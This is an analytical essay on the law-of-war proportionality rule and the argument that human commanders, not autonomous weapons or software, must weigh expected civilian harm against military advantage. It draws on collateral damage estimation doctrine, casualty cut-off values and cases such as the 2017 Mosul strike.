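# The case for human commanders in proportionality judgements about lethal force

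## The proportionality rule and the argument against automating it

In the law of war, the proportionality rule forbids an attack on a military target when the civilian harm the attacker should expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Someone has to make that comparison before any attack that endangers civilians. Many lawyers, roboticists and governments hold that it must be a human commander, because weighing civilian lives against military gain takes a kind of judgement that no algorithm can replicate. The question has become practical as armed forces give software a larger role in finding and striking targets.

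The legal scholar Markus Wagner (2012), in *Autonomy in the Battlespace*, retells a case from P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War* that shows what the comparison involves. A high-ranking general watched two hours of video of a compound, streamed into his office on a different continent. Insurgents went in and out, openly carrying weapons, and there were civilians in the compound too. The general ordered it destroyed, reasoning that the civilians should have known from the insurgents' presence that the compound was now a legitimate target. Wagner calls the general's application of the law debatable at the very least.

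Armed men coming and going may well make a building a lawful target, but the general's reasoning does not settle how much civilian harm its destruction would justify. Civilians who fail to leave are still civilians, and nothing in Wagner's account suggests that the general weighed the number of likely deaths against a particular military gain. Wagner concludes that if a general can apply the rule so doubtfully, it is far from clear whose analysis a programmer should turn into code. A sceptic could instead treat the story as an example of the human judgement that a machine would have to beat.

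### The text of the rule

States wrote the proportionality rule into Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits as indiscriminate any attack that "may be expected to cause" civilian deaths or injuries, damage to civilian objects, or a combination of these, if the harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to refrain from launching one that fails this test.

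Both sides of the comparison are forecasts. An attack is not unlawful merely because it kills many more people than anyone could have foreseen, and an attacker who expected a massacre may have broken the rule even if, by luck, nobody died. The rule also sets no fixed limit on deaths. Wagner points out that even extensive civilian casualties may be lawful if they were not excessive compared with the advantage the attacker anticipated.

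According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the Protocol by June 2025. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. But the rule is also customary law, which arises from the general practice of states and binds them whether or not they have joined a treaty. In *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, part of a study for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005) concluded that state practice establishes the rule as custom in wars between states and in other armed conflicts.

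Some governments were uneasy about the wording of the proportionality rule from the start. France voted against Article 51 because it thought the complexity of paragraph 5 would hamper a country defending itself against an invader, though it later ratified the protocol without entering a reservation to the provision. Several other states feared that the principle itself endangered civilians, but they had no alternative to offer.

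The threshold for individual criminal guilt is higher. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, covers someone who intentionally launches an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm that is "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage. Michael Wells-Greco, whose analysis is reproduced in an article in *JUSTICE* (2025), contrasts this with the Protocol, which says only "excessive". A commander can therefore break the proportionality rule without committing the crime. Some writers would read the stricter standard into the Protocol too, but Wagner answers that its language does not support them.

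### Rules that are easy to confuse with it

Distinction, the separate rule that attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objects, comes before proportionality in the analysis. According to an ICRC casebook, the weapon and tactic must first be lawful, then the target must be lawful, and only then does the attacker ask whether the incidental harm is excessive. CCDCOE's *Proportionality*, an entry in a legal reference work from NATO's cyber defence centre, likewise applies the proportionality rule only to attacks on lawful targets.

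Even distinction, telling combatants from civilians, can be hard. Wagner adapts an example in which soldiers are about to enter a family's compound in search of insurgents who are not there. Two boys wearing the kirpan, a ceremonial Sikh dagger, run towards the gate after a ball, and their father rushes after them, shouting in a language the soldiers do not understand. A crude system might register three hostile figures closing in, two of them armed. But whether they are hostile has a right answer, and better recognition would bring a machine closer to it. If an insurgent leader were in the house, even perfect recognition of everyone present would not settle whether killing him justifies the likely deaths of the boys.

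Precautions in attack are duties to verify the target, to choose means that reduce civilian harm, and to stop an attack that turns out to be unlawful. They apply even when the expected harm is modest. Suppose bombing a depot at noon would kill two passers-by, while waiting until midnight would kill nobody and would not disadvantage the attacker. The noon attack is unlawful even if two deaths would not be excessive for so valuable a depot. In a report on an expert meeting about proportionality, the ICRC treats incidental harm as lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect the remaining harm to be excessive.

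The word "proportionality" has other legal uses, which cause much confusion. In the law of self-defence, it concerns whether a state's use of force as a whole is proportionate to the attack it is answering. In policing, which human rights law governs, an officer's force must be proportionate to the threat a suspect poses, and harm to the suspect counts, whereas the rule for attacks in war does not count harm to enemy fighters. Soldiers may have to work under both the policing rule and the rule for attacks. The ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts in 2015* (2015) notes that states increasingly expect armed forces to carry out law enforcement operations alongside combat.

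### Weapons that select targets and software that proposes them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first issued in October 2025, explains that sensors measure features of the surroundings, such as heat, shape or speed, and the weapon fires when the readings match a stored "target profile", for example the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. This definition does not require artificial intelligence, and it includes landmines and some of the guns that warships use against incoming missiles. Wagner used the term only for machines whose software would decide what to attack, when and how, so he could write in 2012 that nobody had yet used one in combat.

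This difference in definition affects how far the argument applies. In the machines Wagner had in mind, the software judges proportionality, which in practice means that programmers have made the judgement in advance for situations they can only imagine. The objection that software cannot weigh lives against military advantage applies directly to these machines. It has much less force against a naval gun that shoots down missiles, because the gun does not make that judgement. The person who switched it on has already made it, well or badly.

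The ICRC raises a different objection to that kind of weapon. It holds that a human always decides to launch, whatever the weapon's promoters may say about machines "deciding". But the user does not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly where and when. So the user must be satisfied, when activating the weapon, that every strike it might make over the whole area and period of its operation would be lawful. This objection rests on the limits of the commander's knowledge, so one could accept it and still think that software will one day make excellent proportionality judgements.

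A decision-support system is software that gathers information, proposes targets or recommends action while a human formally decides. The ICRC excludes such systems from its paper. They nominally satisfy the argument's conclusion already, because an officer approves each attack. A critic can still use the argument to question whether the officer did any weighing. If the software supplied the target, its importance and the estimate of civilian deaths, and the officer merely approved the result, then either the software made the comparison or nobody did.

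### The early authors

The argument took shape between 2007 and 2012. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, began warning publicly about autonomous weapons in 2007, and in 2009 he published *Death Strikes From the Sky*, an article on drone killings and what he called the calculus of proportionality. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at The New School in New York, had asked in a 2008 paper how just a robot war could be. In 2009 Sharkey and Asaro helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who campaign for limits on such weapons. By 2012 Asaro was arguing that people have a duty not to give machines the authority to kill. He compared the law of war with a trial, which presupposes that humans reach the verdict.

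Wagner's chapter, from the same year, makes the legal version of the argument. He treats recognising certain kinds of military hardware as a largely quantitative task that machines might soon manage, but he considers proportionality qualitative. A weapon applying the rule would have to value the military advantage, decide what level of civilian loss is acceptable, and weigh the two against each other as circumstances change. He found no clear formula for any of these steps. In his view, autonomous weapons could lawfully be used only against remote targets with minimal potential for harm to civilians, which would make them useless for most operations.

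In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic brought the argument to a much wider public with *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. The report argued, among other things, that nobody could program a robot for the endless variety of situations in which the proportionality question arises. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, was more cautious about predicting what machines might become able to do in his 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. Lawyers explain proportionality with notions such as good faith, common sense and the reasonable military commander, a standard based on what a competent commander would have decided with the information available. Heyns thought it remained to be seen how far anyone could translate these notions into a program.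 He asked states for a moratorium while they worked out an answer.

In papers published between about 2010 and 2012, Sharkey split proportionality into an "easy" problem and a "hard" one. The easy problem is how to carry out a strike, once it has been decided on, so that it harms the fewest civilians, perhaps by using a smaller bomb or a different angle of approach. Sharkey accepted that software could help with this, and armed forces do use it in collateral damage estimation, their step-by-step procedure for predicting civilian harm. The hard problem is deciding whether the target is worth any civilian harm.

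In Sharkey's easy problem, the military advantage is fixed and the task is to find the option with the lowest expected civilian harm. A computer that can estimate the harm from each option can rank them without knowing what a life is worth. In the hard problem, expected harm has already been reduced as far as possible, and someone must judge whether the remaining harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Ranking weapons by expected harm cannot settle this. In legal terms, most of the easy problem belongs to precautions in attack, and only the hard problem is the proportionality rule proper. A program that reliably picks the least harmful bomb therefore benefits civilians without applying the proportionality rule.

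Even the easy problem can be difficult. The rule counts deaths, injuries and property damage together, so solving the problem can require choosing between a strike that would probably kill one person and another that would kill nobody but cut off a district's water. The less harmful weapon is also often less likely to destroy the target, in which case *A* is no longer fixed and the choice involves part of the hard problem.

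### The argument step by step

Put together from these writings, the argument runs as follows.

1. The proportionality rule requires a weighing of expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage.
2. The two things weighed have no common unit.
3. The right answer depends on context, and the context changes.
4. Judging well in such cases takes experience.
5. Software cannot supply the judgement that the task therefore requires.
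6. So a human must decide.

The opening premise nearly restates the treaty, but some writers have disputed it. Wagner cites writers, including the American military lawyer W. Hays Parks, who found the principle so vague that they would apply it only to conduct amounting to a direct attack on the civilian population, which would leave little to weigh.

It is also hard to deny that the two quantities lack a common unit. Wagner's example is a tank weighed against dead civilians, for which there is no agreed rate of exchange. The implications are much less clear. People often compare things without a common unit, and "excessive" calls for something rougher than an exact balance. If the lack of a unit made comparison impossible, neither a general nor a computer could do it. So the argument needs the premises that humans can make such comparisons soundly without a unit and that machines cannot.

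The premises about context and experience are better supported as descriptions of the task. The ICRC observes that the advantage from destroying two identical objects can differ as the wider military situation develops, and Wagner ends his discussion of proportionality by calling military experience and legal expertise essential. Neither point shows on its own that software must fail. In 2012 Wagner pictured building the capacity either by programming in every possible decision or by writing decision rules able to handle a myriad of factors. If those are the only two ways, software cannot make a judgement that is not codifiable (one that no complete set of rules can capture). But a system that learns from examples does not need anyone to write the rules down. The argument therefore needs the extra assumption that no machine can make a judgement whose rules no one can state, and this is probably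 the assumption most open to challenge.

The conclusion that a human must decide does not follow from software's inability to judge proportionality unless humans can judge it well enough. If neither could, the conclusion should be that nobody may launch the attack.

The fifth step is a claim about what software can do, so better software could make it false. Wagner hedges it with "at least at this stage", although he suspects that the obstacle may outlast the foreseeable future. A separate claim is that a human should decide even if software could judge as well. Asaro's duty not to delegate killing is of this kind, and Heyns raised the same possibility. Wagner ends by asking whether anyone should allow such systems to kill humans at all. The ICRC makes a legal version of the claim, in which the law of war places its duties on people, who cannot pass the determination of lawfulness to a machine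 process. No test of a machine's accuracy could refute this kind of claim. Diplomats have often left it unclear which of the two claims they mean. In 2019, the government experts who discuss these weapons at the United Nations agreed that human judgement is "essential" to ensure compliance with the law, which supporters of either claim could accept.

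## Estimating civilian harm in numbers

Proportionality judgements compare expected civilian harm with anticipated military advantage, and the harm is much easier to calculate. Staff officers estimate casualties before planned strikes using facts such as a bomb's explosive weight, a building's floor area and the fairly regular hours people keep. Software already does part of this work. If a machine can take over any part of the commander's judgement, it is probably the estimate of civilian harm.

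The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), Instruction 3160.01B for everyone who plans strikes, is the fullest public description of the American procedure. An earlier version (2009) explains more of the reasoning. The French armed forces have their own method, which their doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), presents as a "decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework".

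The law professor Gregory McNeal wrote the first scholarly account of how the American military estimates and reduces civilian harm, *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*. He explained in *Guest Post*, an introduction to the article for the Lawfare blog, that commentators' descriptions of targeted killing did not match what he knew the military did. He found that the military's procedure greatly reduces civilian harm in pre-planned operations when staff follow it, but much of war is unplanned.

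### Five questions and five levels

The Joint Chiefs reduce the method to five questions, which staff must answer before any attack.

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings or environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would another weapon, or another way of using it, reduce the damage and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
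5. Is the harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

Sharkey's "easy" problem is more or less the third question, and his "hard" problem is the first half of the fifth.

Analysts estimate civilian harm through up to five levels of refinement. At each of the first four, a table gives a radius for the weapon's harmful effects. The analyst draws a circle of this radius around the target and looks for civilians or civilian buildings inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops, although the attackers must follow any restrictions on weapon and fuse that the level imposes. Otherwise, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level.

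Level 1 uses a single radius, large enough for almost every non-nuclear weapon in the American inventory. The analyst also confirms that someone has identified the target, and stops if nobody has. At Level 2 the analyst considers precision-guided weapons as a class, and at Level 3 a particular warhead and fuse. At Level 4, bombs must generally explode underground or inside the target, so that earth or walls absorb the fragments, and the analyst considers how well neighbouring buildings would withstand the blast. Only Level 5 produces an estimate of the number of casualties, and a target with both military and civilian functions, such as a power station that supplies a base and a town, always goes on to this level.

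The radii depend on physics and on how much risk the Joint Chiefs chose to allow. For the first three levels, they set the radii so that an unprotected person standing in the open outside the radius has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. The calculation also leaves out people just outside the radius. If twenty of them each faced a 5 per cent risk, the expected number of serious injuries would be one, but the estimate would still be "low". The Joint Chiefs offset some of this by rounding the radii up and adding an allowance for weapons that miss.

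### An invented example

At Level 5, the analyst multiplies the affected floor area by the number of people the building normally holds per unit of area, and then by a "casualty factor", the fraction of those people likely to become casualties. The factor is either 0.25, for people indoors in the outer half of the weapon's radius, or 1.0, for people indoors in the inner half or in outdoor places such as markets. The density comes from a regional table with separate entries for homes, schools, places of worship and so on, by day, by night and during special events.

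Suppose a planned strike would affect 1,200 square metres of floor space in an apartment block near the target, all of it in the outer half of the radius. The commander's casualty cut-off value, above which a higher authority must approve the strike, is 10. All the figures are invented.

| | Night | Day |
|---|---|---|
| People per 100 square metres | 4 | 1 |
| People in the affected space | 48 | 12 |
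| Casualty factor | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Estimated casualties | 12 | 3 |
| Cut-off value of 10 | Exceeded | Not exceeded |

Under the 2015 instruction, the analyst would report a low estimate with the restriction "Day attack only".

Small changes in the inputs can reverse this result. If the flats hold 3.3 people per 100 square metres at night instead of 4, the estimate rounds to 10 and the commander may attack at night too. If the block stands a little closer to the target, the casualty factor rises to 1.0 and the estimates become 48 by night and 12 by day, both above the limit. The estimates quadruple because the method has only two casualty factors, even though the actual risk does not rise so abruptly with distance. Using only two factors keeps the arithmetic simple enough for a person with a worksheet.

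A computer does not need that simplification. The case for automating this calculation is strong, because the multiplication does not require a commander's experience. The Joint Chiefs call the method simple and repeatable, and designed it to work with or without an automated tool. Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, reports that the Pentagon uses a program called the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, which incorporated an earlier estimation algorithm and automated more of the process. A better program could replace the two factors with a smooth curve and update the result until the weapon is released. It could also give a range instead of a single figure, for example that 12 casualties are likely but that there is a one in ten chance of more than 30.

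Faster calculation would help most when a target may soon disappear, because the present procedure is weakest then. An observer on the ground or the aircrew often makes a "field" estimate, typically spoken, which the Joint Chiefs describe as a degraded form of the method that creates an opportunity for more risk. Civilians would probably be no worse off if a reliable computer did that calculation, provided that someone still checked its inputs.

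### The casualty cut-off value

Under the 2015 instruction, each campaign's rules of engagement set the cut-off value. If the estimate was at or below that value, the commander authorized by those rules could approve the strike. If the estimate exceeded the value at every possible time of attack, the decision went to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated it.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, told Defense Daily that the idea of fixing numbers in advance grew out of a missed opportunity on 7 October 2001, the first day of the American war in Afghanistan. The operators of an armed Predator drone had found a man they identified as Mullah Omar, the leader of the Taliban. A military lawyer in Florida objected that nobody knew who the four people around him were. Gersten, who ran the drone operations cell, believed they were bodyguards, but the man drove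 away. Some months later Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the war, held a conference to set the numbers. Gersten said the main purpose was to give commanders an answer to lawyers and other "second guessers".

The limit for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 was 30 civilian casualties. Gersten later served as a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, where values depended on the target. He gives 30 as the figure for someone like Osama bin Laden and says that it was typically zero for a low-level commander. For much of the Obama administration, most targets had a value of zero, until the government relaxed the rules at the end of 2016. (Journalists have also reported casualty limits for Israeli strikes in Gaza.)

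A commander could ask for permission to exceed the limit. Gersten recalls waking General Lloyd Austin, then the head of Central Command, to request a value of 15, and says Austin told him to do as he saw best "100 times out of 100". If he remembers correctly, the limit mainly required commanders to make a telephone call before exceeding it. It may still have saved lives by discouraging officers from proposing some strikes that would have required the call, but one man's recollection is not enough to estimate how many.

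The cut-off value determines who may approve a strike, not whether the expected harm is excessive. In the invented example, three civilian casualties would very probably be excessive if the target were a lorry loaded with spare tyres, even though three is well below the cut-off of 10. If the target were a rocket launcher about to fire on a crowded city, 12 might be acceptable. The worksheet contains nothing about the target's importance, so its number would be the same for either target.

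The wording of the 2015 instruction reflects this limit. Its general overview gives the fifth question in full, covering both excessive harm and who should decide. The appendix on Level 5 states that the casualty estimate answers the fourth and fifth questions, but quotes only the part of the fifth about referring the decision upwards. The duty to avoid excessive harm appears separately, as a requirement of the law of war, with no number attached.

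A supporter of automation could reply that the values used against Islamic State varied with the target. Allowing 30 casualties for bin Laden and none for a junior commander looks like a rough scale for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, which a computer could easily apply. Some researchers have proposed software that would use such estimates to permit or refuse fire. This is a fair objection to the claim that commanders never quantify harm or advantage.

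But people chose those values, partly for political reasons. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who helped design the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, complained to Defense Daily that a limit of zero "far exceeds the standards of international law". He also argued that it gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. He is right that the law permits some expected civilian deaths. In 2009, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that nothing in the method limits or increases a commander's rights and obligations under the law of war. So a program that enforced the cut-off perfectly would be enforcing a government's policy, and it could still approve an excessive attack below the limit.

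Mike Howard, a Pentagon spokesman, told Defense Daily that the department stopped using the value in 2018 and removed it from doctrine because it was neither "effective or useful". Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, a British organisation that tracks civilian deaths, regretted the change. He said that a low number made commanders think about civilians and that strong evidence linked lower values to less civilian harm, although the newspaper did not print that evidence. During Austin's later term as Defense Secretary, it was unclear whether the department would bring the value back. The version of the instruction that dropped the value, 3160.01C, is secret, so the public cannot see how much else changed.

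### What the estimate leaves out

The estimates most obviously omit passers-by. The Joint Chiefs exclude unknown "transient" civilians, such as drivers and pedestrians whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty. If surveillance shows that a crowd gathers every Friday, analysts should count the crowd, but they leave out a family that happens to be walking home. On a busy street, harm to passers-by might be the largest part of the total. A statistical model could help, since it can predict that about ten people will be on a street at noon without identifying them.

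The 2015 method also assumes that weapons work as designed. It makes no allowance for unknown guidance failures or delivery errors, or for secondary explosions, which happen when a strike sets off ammunition or fuel. The Joint Chiefs considered such explosions impossible to predict consistently and told commanders to remain aware of the risk. The 2009 version contains a more general warning that estimates are "perishable".

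A casualty total also does not capture all the harm that the proportionality rule covers. It adds deaths and injuries together, so 12 could mean 12 people killed or 12 people with broken bones. Analysts identify civilian buildings near the target, but the worksheet has no column for the loss of a home.

The later effects of a strike are harder to estimate. Suppose a bomb destroys an electrical substation at night and hurts nobody, but the town's water pumps stop. Over the following weeks, people drink from a polluted river and a hospital's generator runs out of fuel. The casualty worksheet has no line for deaths caused by the loss of water or power, so a planner who relied only on the casualty figure would see zero for the substation. The total does include some indirect dangers, because specialist agencies supply separate casualty estimates for toxic clouds and floods. The procedure also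 treats large water-supply canals as protected objects.

Lawyers disagree about how far along such a chain of consequences an attacker's duty extends, but leaving out foreseeable later harm underestimates the expected civilian harm. Software may help estimate this harm better than a hurried staff officer could, because engineers can model which pumps depend on which substation and how long the reserves would last. They would still need a reliable map of the network and some idea of how soon repair crews could reach it under fire. The crews' arrival time depends on what the attacker plans to do next.

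### Predicted and actual deaths

Checking whether the estimates are accurate means comparing them with the number of people the strikes actually killed or injured. Marc Garlasco, who helped choose Iraqi targets in 2003 and later investigated air strikes for the United Nations, told Defense Daily that the Pentagon had not reconciled the two sets of numbers in more than twenty years. He said investigations on the ground had stopped in 2015. If so, nobody can know whether the models lead to too much force or too little.

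Howard answered that it was generally not practical to isolate a particular tool's effect on civilian casualties, because so many things affect them, including the enemy's behaviour. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed. He said that such statistics were both practical and necessary, because there were observable differences between predicted and actual harm. The newspaper gave no figures for those differences.

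Howard has a point about single strikes. An estimate of three civilian deaths is not necessarily wrong if nobody dies, just as a forecast of a 30 per cent chance of rain is not wrong if the day stays dry. Over hundreds of strikes, however, the average estimate should be close to the average number of civilians killed. Weather forecasters routinely check their forecasts this way.

A method for estimating casualties can be right on average and still underestimate the harm from the strikes that take place, because commanders are more likely to approve strikes with low estimates. Suppose that a hundred possible strikes would each cause 10 casualties, and that a method predicts 6 for half of them and 14 for the rest. Its average prediction is correct, but if commanders carry out only the strikes with estimates of 10 or below, they will expect 6 casualties each time and cause 10. Anyone checking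 the method would need to correct for this, and any software that chose the option with the lowest predicted harm would have the same problem.

The public record shows the gap between expected and actual civilian harm most clearly for a strike in west Mosul on 17 March 2017. American forces dropped a 500-pound-class bomb with a delayed fuse on a building to kill two snipers on its second floor. According to the military's investigation, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know that the civilians were inside. The investigating officer, Brigadier General Matthew Isler, concluded that the approving general would not have authorised the strike if he had known.

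In Mosul a human commander made the decision, as the argument against automation requires, but his judgement could not compensate for the people missing from the estimate. The delayed fuse is a standard way of reducing harm, but an analysis of the bomb's own effects would not have included the explosives in the building. Isler's conclusion suggests that the general would have weighed correctly given the right number. It also means that better information about the building would have saved more lives than a commander with better judgement.

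Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, notes that the US military has admitted that inaccurate or incomplete information led to several operations that may have killed civilians, and that the *New York Times* documented multiple errors in strikes against Islamic State. Its reporters visited bombed sites for investigations in 2017 and 2021, and for the later one they also studied the military's own assessments of reported casualties. Such investigations mainly test the official account after a strike. They can reveal deaths that the military missed, but they can measure the accuracy of estimates made before the strike only if investigators also obtain those estimates.

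Even after an attack, the number of civilians harmed is often uncertain. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that all 153 deaths in the official count for 2025 came from three strikes during the campaign against the Houthi movement in Yemen. The military relied on intelligence, imagery and public reports, without visiting the sites or interviewing witnesses. Airwars had reported that the campaign may have killed at least 258 civilians. The difference may shrink, because the Pentagon was still assessing 15 other incidents. The official report (Department of War, 2026) also contains updates on operations as far back as 2018. An analyst who tested a prediction against the first official count could therefore easily be using the wrong number.

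### Which errors better technology could remove

Test explosions and computer models can improve predictions of how a warhead damages a wall, but not of who is behind it. When Garlasco worked on targets in 2003, his team used old census figures, which he believes biased the results. He later worked with an American university on using combined mobile-phone data to show when people were in an area. Such data should be much better than a population-density table based on peacetime habits, since war empties some districts and crowds displaced families into others. The data would still miss small children and anyone whose phone had no power.

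Detailed information about the neighbourhood does not help if the target itself has been misidentified. In both versions of the instruction, the Joint Chiefs note that most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification. Suppose eight members of a family live in an isolated house that analysts have mistaken for a command post. Because the analysts think everyone inside is an enemy fighter, they count only civilians nearby, and there are none. Their estimate is zero, and would be even with a perfect model of the blast.

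A strike in Iran may have involved an error of this sort. *Hegseth Slashes Pentagon Civilian Protection Staff*, the Ukrainian news site Hvylya's summary of *New York Times* reporting, states that a missile hit a girls' school in Minab on 28 February 2026 and killed 175 people, most of them children. The Pentagon reportedly attributed the strike to a targeting mistake during an attack on a nearby naval base, and an official said that the school's site had once belonged to the base. That would be consistent with an out-of-date record, but the account is second-hand and does not establish how the mistake happened.

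If an old record caused the mistake, a program that relied on the same record would have made it too, only faster. The 2015 instruction requires analysts to warn the commander when they cannot base an estimate on images less than 90 days old. A different program might have caught the mistake by checking the age of every file and comparing old images with new ones to find changes, such as a new playground. Software might well become better at this than a tired analyst.

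Such checks depend on people and records as much as on algorithms. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, with 11 objectives and 133 actions, and inspectors found that the department had made progress (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026). But *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the strategy called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth left only a handful of people to do the work, according to Defense One (2026). A small office remains and told Congress in July 2026 that it was expanding its training programmes, CBS News reported.

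Turse (2026) found in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon had also scrapped a database of records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining staff's work. The assistant may well save them time, but a system that learns to predict civilian casualties needs records of past strikes that include both the casualty estimate and a reliable count of the people harmed, which investigators have to collect.

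## Military advantage and the meaning of "excessive"

Even a perfect casualty estimate would cover only one side of the proportionality comparison. The other side is military advantage, which depends less on physics than on what both armies are trying to do. The treaty does not define "excessive", the word it uses to compare the two.

### What counts as an advantage

Military advantage is the concrete and direct gain that an attacker anticipates from an attack. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the gain should be substantial and relatively close, and attackers should disregard gains that are hardly perceptible or would appear only in the long term. Blowing up an ammunition store the night before an enemy assault meets this standard. An attacker may not weigh a political gain, such as making the enemy's voters tired of the war, against civilian deaths.

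Military advantage matters at two points in the legal analysis. Under Article 52 of the Protocol, an object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. A tank nearly always qualifies, but a road bridge does so only if its location, or armed forces' current or intended use of it, gives it military importance. Once an object qualifies, the size of the advantage helps determine how much expected civilian harm would be excessive.

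Neither question usually arises with the autonomous weapons that armed forces already use. The ICRC reports that these weapons attack "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent or excluded. They need hardly any information about the campaign to recognise a lawful target, and with no civilians nearby there is no civilian harm to weigh against the military advantage. Their success is therefore weak evidence that software could judge proportionality in a town. The ICRC also warns that the constraints on where armed forces use these weapons, and against what targets, are loosening.

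### One strike or the whole attack

Lawyers disagree about how much of a military operation to include when they assess the advantage. In *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, the law lecturer Elliot Winter contrasts destroying a fuel depot with overthrowing a government. He points out that weighing casualties against the overthrow would make a very high number seem proportionate, even for a minor military gain. He reads the Protocol as an attempt to prevent this by tying the assessment to each individual attack.

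But the Protocol defines attacks only as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", which leaves open whether a night's bombing by forty aircraft is one attack or forty. When Britain, Germany and several other states ratified the Protocol, they declared that they would consider the advantage from the attack as a whole, not only from isolated parts.

Suppose an armoured brigade can reach the front over any of three bridges, and destroying all three would delay it by two days. Each strike would probably kill two civilians. The first two strikes achieve almost nothing on their own, because the brigade can still cross elsewhere. The third causes the whole two-day delay. A strict test that assessed each strike separately could forbid the first two and so rule out the entire plan, even if two days' delay would justify six expected deaths.

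The whole-attack reading can hide pointless harm. If the planners add a footbridge that is too weak for armoured vehicles, destroying it gains nothing, but the two deaths expected from that strike may go unnoticed in a total that still looks acceptable. Planners should probably be allowed to count the combined gain only if they also count the combined harm, and should have to drop any strike that adds nothing. They would still have to decide where one attack ends and the next begins. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies bombed targets around the Pas-de-Calais partly so that German commanders would expect the invasion there, and much of the gain from those raids came in Normandy.

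Software could apply whichever boundary its users chose. But a weapon that assessed only its own target would undervalue the first of the three bridges, because the reason for attacking it depends on the plan for the other two.

### One bridge in the course of a day

The value of destroying a single bridge can change just as much. At dawn, an enemy column is an hour away and the troops defending the far bank are badly outnumbered. Destroying the bridge would give the defenders time to dig in, so the advantage is large. At half past six, a patrol finds that the enemy has laid a floating bridge two kilometres upstream. Destroying the original bridge would now delay the column by perhaps twenty minutes, so the advantage is small. By noon the column has crossed, but destroying both bridges might still cut off its fuel. In the afternoon, the defending commander decides to counter-attack over the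 original bridge, so destroying it would now hurt the defenders.

The enemy's alternatives, the hour and the commander's plan have changed, but a camera above the bridge would record the same concrete at dawn and in the afternoon, and the same number of people might be living beside it. No sensor can detect the plan, which exists in orders or perhaps only in the commander's head.

The legal scholar Marco Sassòli argued in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014) that an autonomous weapon would need constant updates on military advantage, both to determine what is a military objective and to apply the proportionality rule.

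A network could provide the updates. Headquarters already send orders, maps and positions digitally, and software could recalculate the column's delay faster than a staff officer. Human pilots often know little about the wider campaign either, and rely on a headquarters to tell them how important a target is. Winter mentions that an enemy may jam communications, but designers could make a weapon stop attacking when it loses its link. This would reduce military effectiveness somewhat and would probably protect civilians. Sassòli's condition is demanding, but it looks like engineers could eventually meet it.

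It is less clear what headquarters should send. If it sends only facts, such as the position of the column and the discovery of the floating bridge, software can calculate a twenty-minute delay. But the military advantage of that delay depends on the army's situation and plans. Twenty minutes might save an army whose reinforcements are fifteen minutes away, and be worthless to one that plans to retreat anyway. Headquarters could instead send a rating, such as "8 until seven o'clock". The weapon would then have a current figure, but a person would have made that part of the judgement. Software might also derive the rating from a list of the commander's goals, and the human contribution would then be choosing and ranking those goals.

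### Three meanings of "qualitative"

Even if the network works and the weapon has good estimates of both the harm and the advantage, someone or something must still judge whether the harm is excessive. In a draft resolution, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) described such judgements as resting on "values and interpretations of the particular situation rather than numbers or technical indicators", but it accepted that well-designed autonomous weapons could comply with the principle of distinction.

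People who call proportionality "qualitative" may mean that lives and military advantage cannot be measured on a common scale, that the threshold for "excessive" is vague, or that reasonable people weigh the two differently. Each claim could be true without the others, and each creates a different problem for a programmer.

Two values are incommensurable if nobody can measure them on a common scale. The philosopher Joseph Raz described a test for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose a commander cannot say whether destroying a radar station matters more or less than sparing a few civilians nearby. If the two mattered equally, destroying a slightly more valuable station would matter more than sparing the civilians. So if the commander still cannot rank them when the station is slightly more valuable, the two were not equal, and no common scale can measure both.

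Incommensurable values can still be easy to compare at the extremes, even without a common unit. Flattening an occupied apartment block to kill one rifleman is plainly excessive, and breaking a window to destroy a missile launcher is not. A program could also judge such cases correctly. Incommensurability makes the judgement difficult only in cases between these extremes, and those are difficult for human commanders too.

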